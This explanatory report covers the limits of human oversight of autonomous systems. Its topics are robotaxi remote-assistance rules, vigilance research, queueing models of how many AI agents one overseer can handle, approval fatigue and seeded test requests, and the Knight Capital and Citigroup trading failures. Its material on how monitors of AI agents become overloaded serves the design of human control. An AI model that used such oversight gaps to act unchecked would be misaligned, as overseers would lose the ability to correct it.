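A California bill, SB 1246, first proposed requiring at least one remote driver or assistant for every three robotaxis. The California Legislature's analysis in *SB 1246 (Cortese)* describes amendments that changed the ratio to one for every five and required a technician to reach the scene of an incident within 20 minutes at least 90% of the time. At such a ratio, Waymo would need 600 people on duty instead of 70 if all its cars were on the road.

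The Reason Foundation's *California Senate Bill 1246 would disrupt autonomous vehicle regulatory modernization* called the original ratio arbitrary because it was not tied to the cars' performance, such as how often they need help. The think tank, which generally opposes regulation, has a good point. Waymo told Markey that its cars need help less and less often per mile, so a ratio that was right in 2026 could be wasteful two years later. But the companies are asking for a rule based on performance while keeping the most relevant performance figure secret.

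Another version of the bill, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 1246*, would instead require enough communications capacity for the largest number of remote sessions that could happen at once. Like the proposed US drone rules, this requirement is based on an emergency rather than an average day. This version would also require remote drivers, but apparently not assistants, to work in the United States and hold a licence valid in California. An earlier version applied these requirements to both groups, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee. The legislature sent the bill to the governor for a decision, according to *Senator Cortese’s SB 1246 Heads to Governor, Demanding Accountability Over Autonomous Vehicles*, from the Office of Senator Dave Cortese.

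Some members of Congress want stricter rules on where remote staff work. Hoodline's *Capitol Hill Puts Robot Rigs on a U.S.-Only Leash* (2026) describes a House bill from May that would require all remote assistants, dispatchers and remote drivers for driverless trucks to be in the United States. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey (2026) has also promised a bill covering remote staff's location and qualifications, delays in their connection to the cars, and what companies must report.

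### Why the person can be slow

At 30 mph a car covers about 40 metres in three seconds. Waymo's assistants take seconds to answer, so they can't prevent a collision, and none of the legal schemes for advising a self-driving car relies on them to do so. The car has to avoid the collision itself. If it can't continue, it has to reach a safe fallback, known in the rules as a "minimal risk condition", without waiting for human help.

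Aurora says that if no assistant replies, for any reason, its truck should remain safe and might pull off the freeway by itself. EU rules from 2022 for approving fully automated vehicles require companies to plan for the same case. According to the French Ministry for Transportation's summary, the scenarios used to assess a vehicle that depends on a remote overseer should include one in which the overseer is absent. After a crash, the car may not drive on until its own checks, a person or both have confirmed that it is safe.

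This also weakens one of Markey's objections to overseas staff. He notes in his report that Waymo's signals take about 250 milliseconds to travel one way from its centres abroad, compared with 150 within the United States, and cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The extra tenth of a second would matter to someone steering the car, but it makes very little difference to an assistant who needs several seconds to look at the picture and answer. It matters more whether assistants in Manila or Michigan know the local traffic rules.

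A stop that is safe for the car can still be a nuisance or a danger to other people. Tesla (2026) told California's utilities regulator that Waymo cars stopped in traffic lanes and in the middle of intersections during a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025. Tesla is a competitor, but Waymo (2026) also acknowledged in a filing that emergency workers had moved two of its cars by hand. By Tesla's account, Waymo had designed its cars to request confirmation from an assistant when traffic lights go dark. One power cut can therefore trigger hundreds of these requests at once, when ambulances need the road.

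A drone over closed ground can land almost anywhere inside its fence, but a taxi needs a place to pull over. If there isn't one, how quickly a human responds matters again. The human may have no time to prevent a crash but perhaps a few minutes to clear an intersection, and a company can meet that limit only with enough staff.

### Are assistants drivers by another name?

Philip Koopman, an engineer who studies the safety of self-driving cars, thinks the industry uses the word "assistant" to put off a question about accountability. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), he argues that all robotaxis in effect have remote drivers, and that the important question is whether the car and the person together are acceptably safe.

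Most of the companies reply that their assistants can't steer or brake, though Tesla's can at low speed. According to Markey's report, all seven also said that their cars would ignore dangerous advice. Waymo gives the example of a car that delayed taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it. Waymo also had the testing company TÜV SÜD audit its programme in 2025, and the auditors confirmed that the work fitted the industry's definition of remote assistance. A consortium of companies in the business wrote that definition, though, and Aurora told Markey that it had led the effort.

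Aurora's remote assistants, who advise heavy trucks, work 12-hour shifts. If California classed them as remote drivers, they would need state permits and come under truckers' hours rules, which generally allow at most 11 hours of driving after a rest.

Markey's report describes a case that tests the companies' defence. Citing the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates transport accidents, it says that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out after relying on wrong information from an assistant. The car's ability to reject bad advice did not help. A car can use its own sensors to check a suggested path for cyclists, but if it needs a person to tell it what a sign or a flashing light means, it may have no better source to check the answer against.

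The companies are right that an assistant isn't a driver, since nobody who joins for a few seconds can be responsible for the whole trip. But the school bus case shows that an assistant can cause a dangerous manoeuvre, and the law can address that without treating the assistant as the driver. In Germany and France, anyone who approves a self-driving car's manoeuvre already needs qualifications or an authorisation for that task. Whatever the company called the job, a Waymo assistant doing this work in Paris would need a personal authorisation and a licence for that type of vehicle.

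## How much can one person supervise?

The proposed US drone rules would forbid a company from assigning a coordinator more aircraft than that person can safely manage, and California lets robotaxi companies decide how many assistants they need. Both approaches depend on knowing how much one person can manage. Psychologists and engineers have studied this since the 1940s and have found that the limit depends on how long the person has been watching, how many machines there are, and how rarely anything goes wrong.

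### Time on watch

During the Second World War, British aircrews over the Bay of Biscay hunted German submarines by watching radar screens for small blips. These trained and motivated observers missed more blips the longer they watched, according to the National Academies' *Vigilance and Target Detection*. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025) reports that the air force commissioned the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem in 1943.

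Mackworth built a task as dull as the real one, in which a pointer moved round a blank white dial in equal steps, one every second. Occasionally it skipped a step, and the volunteer had to report it. Shalev, in *Mackworth’s clock is still ticking*, puts the rate at 12 skips in 20 minutes, or one in every 100 movements. Some volunteers watched for an hour, some for two hours, and some for two half-hours with a half-hour break between them.

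In a two-hour vigilance experiment, people's accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half-hour and then more slowly for the rest of the session, according to the National Academies. Psychologists call this the vigilance decrement. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15 minutes. An overseer on a two-hour watch therefore spends most of it at the lower level of accuracy. An overseer who is 10% less accurate is still useful as one safeguard among several, but a company with no other safeguard should judge its overseers by their accuracy in the second hour.

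Breaks work well. Volunteers who rested for half an hour came back as sharp as they had started. When Mackworth telephoned some volunteers after an hour to encourage them, they immediately did much better, although waiting for the call had made them worse overall. Warning others to expect more signals during a coming danger period made no difference. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) describes another early experiment in which a 30-second interruption every five minutes greatly reduced the decline. It adds that telling people how well they are doing also helps, but urging them to be especially attentive does not. The phone call probably worked because it interrupted the task, not because it encouraged the volunteers.

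Psychologists still disagree about what goes wrong. The watcher may become worse at telling a signal from a harmless event, may become more reluctant to report one, or may stop looking for a while. In one experiment that Klein and Feltmate review, volunteers read a stream of words and responded to the names of four-legged animals. One group's stream also contained creatures without four legs, which are easy to mistake for targets. Responses to the targets and these near misses showed that people had become more cautious over time but no worse at telling the two apart. Hemmerich and colleagues report that recent studies find more caution and more lapses of attention, but that results are mixed on whether people also become less able to tell signals from harmless events. The caution may be a sensible adjustment, because people tend to start a watch expecting more signals than there are and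 report fewer as they learn how rare signals are.

Control room overseers usually watch more than one display, which may help or hurt their performance. The National Academies cite one study in which people watched three displays and their performance began to decline from the first signal. In another set of experiments, people watched between 6 and 36 sources for several hours and their performance declined very little, although they missed some signals throughout. The pace of harmless events has a clearer effect. People miss more signals when those events come quickly, even if the proportion of signals stays the same. This is a concern for anyone supervising coding agents by reading their logs, since three busy agents produce a new entry about every eight seconds.

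### Limits on working hours

This table gives the main US limits on duty hours in 2026.

| Job | Longest spell of work | Rest | Longer-term limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airline pilots (no relief crew) | 9 to 14 hours on duty | 10 hours before each duty period | 100 hours of flying in 28 days, 1,000 in 365 days |
| Air traffic controllers | 10 hours of controlling traffic | 10 hours between shifts, 12 after a midnight shift | One full day off in every seven |
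| Nuclear plant operators | 16 hours in any 24, 26 in any 48 | Usually 10 hours between shifts, and 34 hours in a row every nine days | 72 hours in any seven days |

The airline limits take account of the body clock. Under *Table B to Part 117* in the eCFR, the government's online copy of federal regulations, a pilot who makes one flight may be on duty for 14 hours after an 8 a.m. start, but only nine after a 2 a.m. start. The limit also falls as the number of flights rises, to 11.5 hours for a pilot who starts at 8 a.m. and makes seven. The eCFR's *Cumulative limitations* sets the caps on total flying.

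Long flights need extra pilots. CustomsMobile's *Flight time limitation* gives a maximum of 13 hours of flying with three pilots and 17 with four. Airlines must also report every breach of the daily limits to the FAA, with the scheduled hours, actual hours and reason. The Federal Register's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) explains that the FAA uses these reports to see whether airlines are scheduling realistically. If an airline's planned 13-hour days regularly run to 15, bad luck is not enough to explain every overrun.

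Controllers' rest has been harder to protect because there are too few controllers. The FAA's *Basic Watch Schedules* required 12 hours off both before and after a midnight shift. A later notice, also called *Basic Watch Schedules*, suspended the requirement for the hours before the shift for 2026. FLYING's *FAA Modifies Rest Rules for Air Traffic Controllers* quotes the FAA as saying that the shorter 10-hour rest gives more flexibility to staff busy evenings. The FAA and the controllers' union also agreed in 2024 to develop a policy on minimum rest breaks within shifts, during which controllers could nap if staffing allowed. Under the FAA's *Relief Periods* (2026), in force since August, supervisors must not let anyone sleep in the rooms where controllers handle traffic, so controllers have to nap elsewhere.

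The eCFR's *Work hours* also requires nuclear plants to give staff regular days off or keep their hours to an average of no more than 54 a week over up to six weeks. Each plant must compare its staff's hours with their performance every year. Pillsbury, a law firm, describes a June 2026 proposal that would let plants replace the ordinary limits for up to 60 days when outside conditions, such as a disaster, force staff to stay on site.

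None of these limits would prevent a vigilance decrement. Nuclear operators are allowed to work for 16 hours, while Mackworth's volunteers were already about 10% less accurate after half an hour. But the volunteers were watching for one faint signal, whereas nuclear operators have alarms to alert them to most faults, and colleagues and other work to keep them awake to problems. An overseer whose main job is to notice trouble without an alarm is closer to Mackworth's volunteers and needs limits on how long they watch without a break.

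Air traffic control comes closer to having such limits. CANSO, an association of air traffic control providers, recommends at most two hours of work without a break, or 90 minutes with radar. PPRuNe Radar (2008), in *ATC VOLUNTARY OVERTIME BAN*, a post on an aviation forum, quotes a British rule of the time that required a 30-minute break for every two hours on duty. At quiet units, controllers could work for up to four hours before a longer break. Lighter work may be less tiring, but the clock test suggests that having little to do also strains attention. Britain has since replaced this scheme. Each provider must now design its own rosters using scientific principles and its own data, according to the CAA's *Fatigue in air traffic management*.

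Airport security has a rule that fits the laboratory evidence much better. Under EU Regulation 2015/1998, people who screen X-ray images of cabin bags should normally work for no more than 20 minutes at a time, then spend at least 10 minutes away from the images. The rule applies only when the images arrive without interruption. It is expensive because keeping two screens in constant use takes three people, but the person away from the images can do other work, such as searching bags.

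### Fan-out

Robotics researchers use a measure called fan-out to estimate how many machines one person can handle. It depends on neglect time (NT), which is how long a machine can work alone before it needs help, and interaction time (IT), which is how long the person takes to help it:

FO = NT/IT + 1

Suppose an AI agent works alone for 29.5 minutes and then needs half a minute of help. While it is working, the overseer can help 29.5/0.5 = 59 other agents. With the first agent, that makes a fan-out of 60.

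For this to work, the agents would have to take turns perfectly, each asking for help at the moment the overseer finishes with the previous one. In practice two will ask at once and one of them will wait. Researchers therefore add waiting time (WT) to the formula:

FO = NT/(IT + WT) + 1

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell tested this correction in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* (2008), using a simulation of one person controlling several drones. They counted the time a drone waits in a queue, the time the person needs to understand its situation after switching to it, and the time before the person notices that it needs help. Including all this waiting cut the predicted number of drones one person could control by up to 67%. The largest part of that drop came from delays in noticing that a drone needed help. Even when the drones ran themselves and the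 person stepped in only for exceptions, the predicted number fell by 36%.

If a machine reliably asks for help, an overseer doesn't have to notice the problem first. But the machine can ask only about problems it recognises. A coding agent that has misunderstood its task may carry on for hours without asking for help, and under the fan-out formula it would appear to have a long neglect time.

### An example with 40, 50 and 60 agents

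Queueing theory gives a way to calculate how long requests wait for an answer. Suppose each agent asks for help twice an hour on average and the overseer takes an average of half a minute to answer. The simplest suitable model, M/M/1, has one overseer who answers requests in order. Requests arrive at random at a steady average rate, and answer times vary randomly around their average. The gaps between requests and the answer times both follow exponential distributions. The formulas need only λ, the average number of requests arriving per hour, and μ, the average number the overseer could answer in an hour of constant work, which is 120 here.

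If agents send λ requests an hour and the overseer can handle μ an hour, the overseer is busy for a share λ/μ of the time. A request waits an average of (λ/μ)/(μ − λ) hours before the overseer starts on it. With forty agents sending 80 requests an hour and an overseer who can handle 120, the overseer is busy for 80/120, or 67%, of the time, and the mean wait is 0.67/(120 − 80) hours, or one minute.

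| Agents | Requests per hour | Overseer busy | Mean wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 80 | 67% | 1 minute |
| 50 | 100 | 83% | 2.5 minutes |
| 55 | 110 | 92% | 5.5 minutes |
| 60 | 120 | 100% | No limit: the queue keeps growing |

Going from 40 agents to 50 adds 25% more work but makes the wait two and a half times as long. Adding five more agents more than doubles the wait again. This happens because the overseer can't use idle time to handle requests that haven't arrived yet. If nobody asks for help for five minutes and then ten agents ask at once, the queue is just as long as it would have been without the quiet spell. At 60 agents, the overseer has no spare time to clear a backlog, so the queue grows without end, even though 60 is within the fan-out limit.

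The model uses a constant request rate however many requests are already waiting, which fits agents that put a question aside and carry on with other work. If each of 60 agents instead stops until it gets an answer, the queue can't exceed 60 requests, and new requests arrive more slowly as more agents wait. The mean wait is then only about three minutes, with the overseer busy 91% of the time. The company may not notice anything wrong except that its agents finish less work.

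The half-minute in the example also has to include the time the overseer needs to understand what an agent is doing. *Balancing Automation and Human Oversight* (Saghafian, Alsos and colleagues, 2025) cites a review which found that people in automated vehicles often need about 27 seconds to recover from another task before they can take over. Reading an agent's question is a different job, but if the overseer needed an extra 27 seconds each time, 40 agents would be far too many, and even 32 would create more work than one person could do.

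Sharing a queue shortens waits considerably. One overseer with 40 agents is busy 67% of the time, and the mean wait is a minute. If two overseers share a queue from 80 agents, each is just as busy, but the mean wait falls to 24 seconds because one can often answer while the other is occupied. With ten overseers and 400 agents, the mean wait is less than two seconds. A rule that fixes only the supervision ratio would treat all three arrangements as equal. Waymo's common pool of assistants has the advantage of a shared queue, though the person who answers may know nothing about the car's last hour.

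In *Non-Technological Challenges for the Remote Operation of Automated Vehicles*, Goodall (2020) used Erlang C, the version of this model for many overseers, which call centres use to plan staffing. He estimated that about 19,000 people could assist every car in the United States, including night shifts and days off, if each car asked for help once in 397 hours and each request took five minutes. In a pool this large, making the target for unanswered requests ten million times stricter required only about 6% more staff. The 397-hour figure is optimistic. It comes from how often Waymo's cars stopped driving themselves in 2018 tests, and Goodall notes that cars without a test driver might ask for help more often.

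He also tested an emergency that put a million extra cars on the road at the busiest hour of the night shift. More than half of the requests had to wait, but only for eight seconds on average. In this test, though, each car still asked for help at its usual rate. During the San Francisco power cut, cars asked more often because they all met the same problem, which breaks the assumption that requests arrive independently. The same could happen to agents that rely on one database. If it failed and all 40 agents in the example asked for help at once, the last would wait nearly 20 minutes.

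### Busy for 70% of the time

In these calculations, the overseer performs equally well whether the queue is short or long. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Mary Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how people perform as the load increases. They asked 42 US Navy personnel to answer messages while supervising 8, 12 or 16 simulated missiles that flew themselves but sometimes needed new targets. With 16 missiles, participants did significantly worse on three measures of performance and knew less about what was going on. Cummings and Guerlain concluded that performance drops when a person is busy about 70% of the time.

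Part of the explanation is that requests wait longer as the operator gets busier. In the M/M/1 model, when the operator is busy 70% of the time, the mean wait is a little over twice the time it takes to handle one request. At 90%, it is nine times the handling time. People also use the time between tasks to look around, check earlier decisions and plan the next ones. This time isn't counted as busy, but without it they can only react to requests as they come in.

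In the agent example, 70% corresponds to 42 agents, well short of the fan-out maximum of 60. The threshold is a useful warning sign but not a precise limit, because the experiment compared only three numbers of missiles, and a person who makes difficult decisions may tire well before 70%. A company also needs to count all of the overseer's work, including messages, paperwork and conversations with colleagues, or it will underestimate how busy the overseer is.

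### How air traffic control and nuclear plants set their limits

Air traffic control already sets limits by adding up the time that tasks take. Each sector of the sky has one controller or a small team. The CAPAN method, from the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, assigns a time to each task, such as talking to a pilot, handing a flight to the next sector or solving a conflict between two routes. A computer then simulates the traffic and adds up the time the controller spends on these tasks. The sector is full when the total reaches 42 minutes in an hour, or 70%.

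If an average flight needed 100 seconds of work, for example, the sector could take 25 flights an hour. If crossing routes or bad weather raised this to 140 seconds, it could take only 18. Working time is a better measure than the number of aircraft alone because it increases when the aircraft become harder to handle.

The FAA uses a simpler calculation. It divides the average time a flight spends in the sector by 36 seconds and caps the result at 18 aircraft. A sector that takes six minutes to cross therefore starts with a limit of ten aircraft at once, which managers can adjust by up to three to suit local conditions. When a forecast exceeds the limit, traffic managers get an alert and can delay or reroute flights before the controller is overloaded. They can also split a busy sector between two teams. A limit is little use if all the work arrives anyway, so an overseer of AI agents would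 likewise need someone to hold back new jobs or take over some of the agents.

Nuclear regulators set a minimum crew instead of a maximum workload. Section 50.54(m) of the US nuclear regulations requires a plant with one reactor running to have at least two senior operators and two other licensed operators on each shift. A plant running two reactors from one control room needs at least two senior operators and three others. A senior operator must always be in the control room, and each reactor must have a licensed person at its controls. The crew has to be large enough to handle an accident, even though it may have little to do on a quiet night.

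Newer reactor designs challenge this rule. In 2021 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission accepted a plan by NuScale, which designs small reactors, for three licensed operators to run up to 12 reactors from one control room. NuScale had tested crews in a simulator, including during simulated accidents, whereas the waiver for 50 drones per pilot required no such tests. The reactors can also cool themselves without human action, so the crew has fewer urgent tasks. PolicyRisk's *NRC Speeds Up Approval for Sci-Fi Nuclear Reactors* reports that newer licensing rules, Part 53, allow smaller crews and remote operation.

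### Watching several cars at once

People who must spot problems themselves can supervise far fewer machines than people who wait for requests. Researchers led by Coventry University asked experienced drivers to watch three to nine simulated self-driving cars in a mock control room. Moran (2025), in *How many autonomous vehicles can one person monitor?*, reports that the participants could not drive the cars and only decided whether a standby driver needed to step in when something looked wrong.

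People did best when supervising about five cars. Performance held steady up to seven and fell considerably at nine. With only three cars, some called for the standby driver too often, perhaps because they had too little to do and became overalert. Messages from the cars helped when they were clear and timely, but too many were distracting.

Participants took 13 seconds on average to respond, which is too slow to prevent most collisions. The university said one person can safely monitor five cars, but that holds only if the cars can handle urgent dangers alone. The participants had little experience of monitoring, so trained staff might manage more. But the participants also knew that they were in an experiment and that something would soon go wrong, while operators in a real control room usually have no such warning.

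The study doesn't contradict Waymo's ratio of roughly 43 cars for each assistant on duty, because Waymo's assistants answer requests, while the Coventry participants watched continuously. A regulator that copied either number without checking which of these jobs the overseer does could be wrong by a factor of eight.

### When failures are rare

Making a machine more reliable may not make it easier to supervise, even though it needs fewer interventions. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper about industrial plants and aircraft. She argued that designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but leave people to do whatever the designers can't automate. These remaining tasks are often the hardest. The overseer also loses the skill to do them, because the machine now does the everyday work that used to provide practice.

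Bainbridge saw a similar problem with monitoring. Companies install an automatic system because it can do the job better than a person, and then ask a person to check that it does so properly. If the system takes more factors into account than a person can, or decides faster, the person can't check each decision as it happens. She concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need human help, may need the most investment in training their overseers.

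Later experiments measured how people change when they rely on a machine. Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh (1993) gave volunteers a flight simulator in which they had to steer and manage fuel by hand while an automatic system dealt with engine faults. The volunteers also had to notice when the system failed to deal with a fault. They noticed about 33% of these failures when the system's reliability stayed constant, and about 82% when it switched between high and low every ten minutes. The researchers called the lower detection rate complacency, but it appeared only when people had other work. Volunteers who only had to watch the engine system did much better. Those with several tasks may have been sensibly giving their attention to the ones that seemed to need it more.

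A machine's advice can also make people ignore other evidence, an effect called automation bias. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick (1999) asked students to fly a simulated aircraft and respond to events shown on its instruments. Half of them had a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended actions, but sometimes made mistakes. When the aid failed to mention an event, students who had it responded correctly 59% of the time, compared with 97% for those without it. When the aid recommended the wrong action, they followed it about 65% of the time, even though instruments they knew were accurate showed it was wrong. Mosier and other colleagues found similar errors among professional pilots, so experience doesn't seem to prevent them.

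Overseers can also lose track of what is happening, which researchers call a loss of situation awareness. Mica Endsley, who developed much of the theory, divides situation awareness into noticing what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In a 1995 experiment by Endsley and Esin Kiris, people made navigation decisions with different amounts of help from a computer. When the computer failed, those who had left all the decisions to it took longer to recover than those who had been making them alone. The first group had seen the same information but understood it less well. Saghafian and colleagues call the general problem the "automation conundrum", in which an overseer becomes less aware of a system's state and less able to step in as the system becomes more reliable.

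The machines in all these experiments failed often, because a session of an hour or two has to include some failures to study. Commercial systems fail far less, so their overseers may be even less prepared. Suppose one in 1,000 requests from the 40 agents is dangerous. The overseer answers 640 requests in an eight-hour shift, and so sees a dangerous one in slightly fewer than half of shifts. At 67% busy, the overseer is within the 70% threshold and has time to read each request, but the last several hundred have probably all been fine. Approval fatigue can therefore set in even when the workload is reasonable. Halving the number of agents would give the overseer more time for each request, but they would encounter dangerous ones even less often.

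### Can a rule make up for rare failures?

Duty-hour limits, sector capacities and minimum crews do not deal directly with this problem, but some other rules require overseers to practise. US nuclear operators must work at least seven eight-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts every three months to keep their licences active. These shifts keep them familiar with the plant but may all be quiet. Operators must also pass an operating test every year, usually in a simulator, where instructors can create an accident that the operators may never see in their careers.

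Vigilance research partly supports this approach. According to the National Academies, people who practise with frequent signals later detect more of them, even when they have become rare. But an employer can't learn from a yearly simulator session whether someone is paying attention at 3 a.m. on an ordinary shift.

Airport security goes further by adding false threats to real work. Software inserts images of guns or bombs into the X-ray pictures of passengers' bags, and the officer immediately learns whether they spotted the threat. EU rules govern how airports use these images. The false threats make signals more frequent and provide feedback, both of which improved detection in the laboratory. They also give the employer a measure of each person's performance, which a record of hours worked does not provide.

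An operating organisation could do the same with AI agents by adding a few harmful requests to the overseer's queue, with safeguards so that approving them has no effect. If an overseer approved half of them, the organisation would learn that its human check was weak before a real failure occurred. However, the test requests would add to the workload, and overseers might learn to recognise them. They also can't test whether an overseer would catch a failure that nobody expected, which may be when a person is most needed.

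## What happens when a machine acts faster than people can respond?

An overseer can stop a machine in the middle of an action only if there is enough time to notice the trouble, understand it, decide what to do and do it. As a condition:

time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to act < time budget

Suppose the wind is pushing a delivery drone at 10 metres a second towards the edge of its permitted area, 600 metres away. The overseer has 60 seconds to turn it back. If the overseer needs 10 seconds to notice the alert, 15 to understand it, 10 to decide and 5 to send a command, the drone turns back after 40 seconds, with 200 metres to spare. But if the alert comes just as the overseer starts a 40-second job on another drone, the response takes 80 seconds and the drone leaves the area.

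A share trade fails the condition even when the overseer has nothing else to do. According to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), computers route orders in milliseconds or even microseconds. Someone waiting with a finger on a button takes about a fifth of a second just to press it when a light comes on. A file deletion that takes 0.3 seconds, the median for tool calls in Zhu and colleagues' logs, would also fail. Better training or fewer agents per person can't make overseers fast enough to respond in time.

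The time a person has to respond starts with the first sign they could notice, so a company can sometimes lengthen it by making that sign appear earlier. For example, a coding agent might list the files it plans to delete, then pause for a minute before deleting them. If the agent has to wait for approval, the overseer can take as long as necessary.

### Speed and volume

Making agents wait for approval prevents them from finishing an action before anyone can react, but it doesn't help when there are too many actions to review, even if each one leaves plenty of time. An overseer who works 42 minutes an hour, the limit in air traffic control, and needs half a minute per request can answer 84 requests an hour. If 1,000 agents each make two requests an hour, the company needs 24 overseers.

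Remedies for machines that act too fast often don't help when people have too much to review, and vice versa. Hiring ten more people to watch a log won't stop a deletion that finishes before anyone can react, and an approval button is little help to someone with 2,000 requests waiting. Stock markets, airlines and air defence crews faced at least one of these problems long before AI agents existed.

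### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a US broker that accounted for about 10% of trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, its computers made unwanted trades for 45 minutes, and the company lost more than $460 million. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes what went wrong.

The New York Stock Exchange was starting a new programme for small investors' orders that morning. Knight had written new code for the system that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to exchanges. The code reused an on/off setting that had once activated a function called Power Peg. Knight had stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on its servers. In 2005 Knight moved the code that counted how many shares had already traded, so Power Peg no longer stopped when an order was complete, and nobody tested it again after the change.

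In late July a technician copied the new code to seven servers and missed the eighth. Knight didn't require a second person to check the work. When the market opened on 1 August, the eighth server ran Power Peg instead of the new code. The server turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, or about 1,500 a second.

No one could have stopped an individual trade, but Knight had time to prevent most of the damage. From 8:01 a.m. an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled". The market didn't open until 9:30. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

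At the opening, senior staff saw a large position building up in one of Knight's accounts. The account had a $2 million limit, but nothing connected that limit to the system that sent the orders. The staff's monitoring screen didn't show the limit or raise an alarm, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. Knight ended the 45 minutes with about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, so at the average pace it would have passed the limit in less than a second.

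Knight's engineers then tried to find the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which activated Power Peg on those servers as well. The SEC found that Knight had no procedures for staff to follow in such an incident and needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market.

The staff noticed the problem quickly but didn't understand it in time, and nobody disconnected the system in the meantime. If the losses built up evenly, they came to about $10 million a minute, so someone with the authority to disconnect the system without knowing what was wrong could have saved roughly $400 million by doing so after five minutes.

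### Blocking the order before it leaves

Knight had broken Rule 15c3-5, which the SEC had adopted in November 2010, partly because of a calculation about faulty trading programs. If a program sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at $20, a two-minute delay in detecting the fault lets through 120,000 orders worth $720 million. The SEC concluded that checks made after a trade are inadequate, so brokers must have controls that block orders before they reach the market if they exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be mistakes. With limited exceptions, the broker must manage these controls directly, even when a customer's computer generates the orders.

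The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, five months before the failure, but it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply. The SEC found the certificate defective. The chief executive had not noticed the wording and believed the controls complied. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements. Yearly certification makes clear who is answerable, but none of the nine people who signed at Knight had discovered that the limits were not connected to anything. Knight paid $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

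European rules are more detailed about the machine itself. The main text is a technical standard called RTS 6. The UK kept a version of it after leaving the EU, which the FCA Handbook lists as *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017). Before a firm uses a trading algorithm, it must limit the price, value and number of the algorithm's orders, the positions the algorithm can build up, and the number of products and markets it trades in. Separate controls must block orders that are unusually large or too far from the expected price, and cap how many messages the firm sends.

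RTS 6 also requires a throttle that counts how many times a strategy has repeated. After a set number, the system switches off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. This makes human involvement practical, because the person makes one decision while the system is off instead of thousands while the market is moving. A throttle on Power Peg could have halted it within seconds.

Firms must also have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. It can't reverse completed trades, so it is most useful for orders that take time to execute and would have done little about the trades Knight had already made. The FCA Handbook requires firms to have the trading equivalent of a safe fallback, which is the ability to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market.

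The trader in charge of the algorithm must monitor it in real time, and so must a risk team that doesn't report to that trader. Their systems must alert them within five seconds of an event. Knight was making about 7,400 trades every five seconds, so even a perfect alert is too late to prevent the early harm. It is useful for deciding what to do once automatic limits have contained the problem.

Since January 2017, FINRA, the body through which American brokers regulate their own industry, has required individuals to register and pass the same exam as securities traders if they are primarily responsible for designing, developing or significantly modifying a trading algorithm, or for supervising that work day to day. This makes sense for machines that no one can correct in real time, because people make the important decisions before the machine runs. But the rule is aimed at the people in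 charge rather than every programmer, so the technician who missed Knight's eighth server probably wouldn't have needed to register.

### A $444 billion mistake at Citigroup

Ten years after Knight's failure, an error at Citigroup tested several of these safeguards at once. On 2 May 2022, a public holiday in Britain, a trader in London wanted to sell $58 million of shares but typed the figure into the field for the number of units. This created an order to sell $444 billion of shares in 349 companies. The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) describes what happened next.

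The trader's screen showed 711 warnings in one pop-up, with only the top 18 lines visible without scrolling. According to the Bank of England's *Final notice from BoE and PRA to Citigroup Global Markets Limited*, 65 of the warnings were hard blocks, which a trader can't override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader overrode all of them without realising the mistake. The trader then clicked "OK" on a second pop-up, which asked for final confirmation and gave the total value of the remaining order as about $196 billion, more than 3,000 times the intended amount.

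Automatic controls did much better, stopping about 94% of the mistaken order. They blocked $255 billion before it reached the selling algorithm and suspended another $163 billion while the algorithm was running. Fourteen minutes after placing the order, the trader cancelled what was left. By then the algorithm had sold $1.4 billion of shares, and an index of European shares had briefly fallen by just over 4%. Citigroup lost $48 million, and the FCA fined it £27.8 million.

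The monitoring staff did not intervene in time. Because of staff leave, the usual monitoring desk had handed over to another desk, which didn't escalate any of the 284 alerts the order produced. A separate risk team's software had filtered out all but eight of these alerts. That team emailed about the order 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled it, got no reply, and followed up four hours later.

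The trader was able to cancel most of what remained because the algorithm was slow. It was set to spread the sales over the day in small pieces, so it had sold less than 1% of the $189 billion it received. Knight's system would have sold far more in 14 minutes. Companies could also slow AI agents down when a job isn't urgent. If an agent sends 50,000 customer emails over five hours instead of all at once, someone who spots a wrong price after ten minutes can stop about 97% of them.

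*Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), from the EU's markets regulator, ESMA, followed a review prompted by the 2022 crash. It found that most firms had controls that act before a trade, but that these were not always robust. The briefing states that the rules on algorithmic trading apply even when a trader authorises every order, if a computer chose the price, timing or another detail of the order. A firm also stays fully responsible for algorithms it buys from others, and must be able to suspend them without the supplier's consent. The briefing isn't binding, but CMS's *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, a law firm's summary, describes hard blocks as mandatory and soft warnings as strongly recommended, which seems the right priority after the Citigroup case.

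### When the machine outranks the controller

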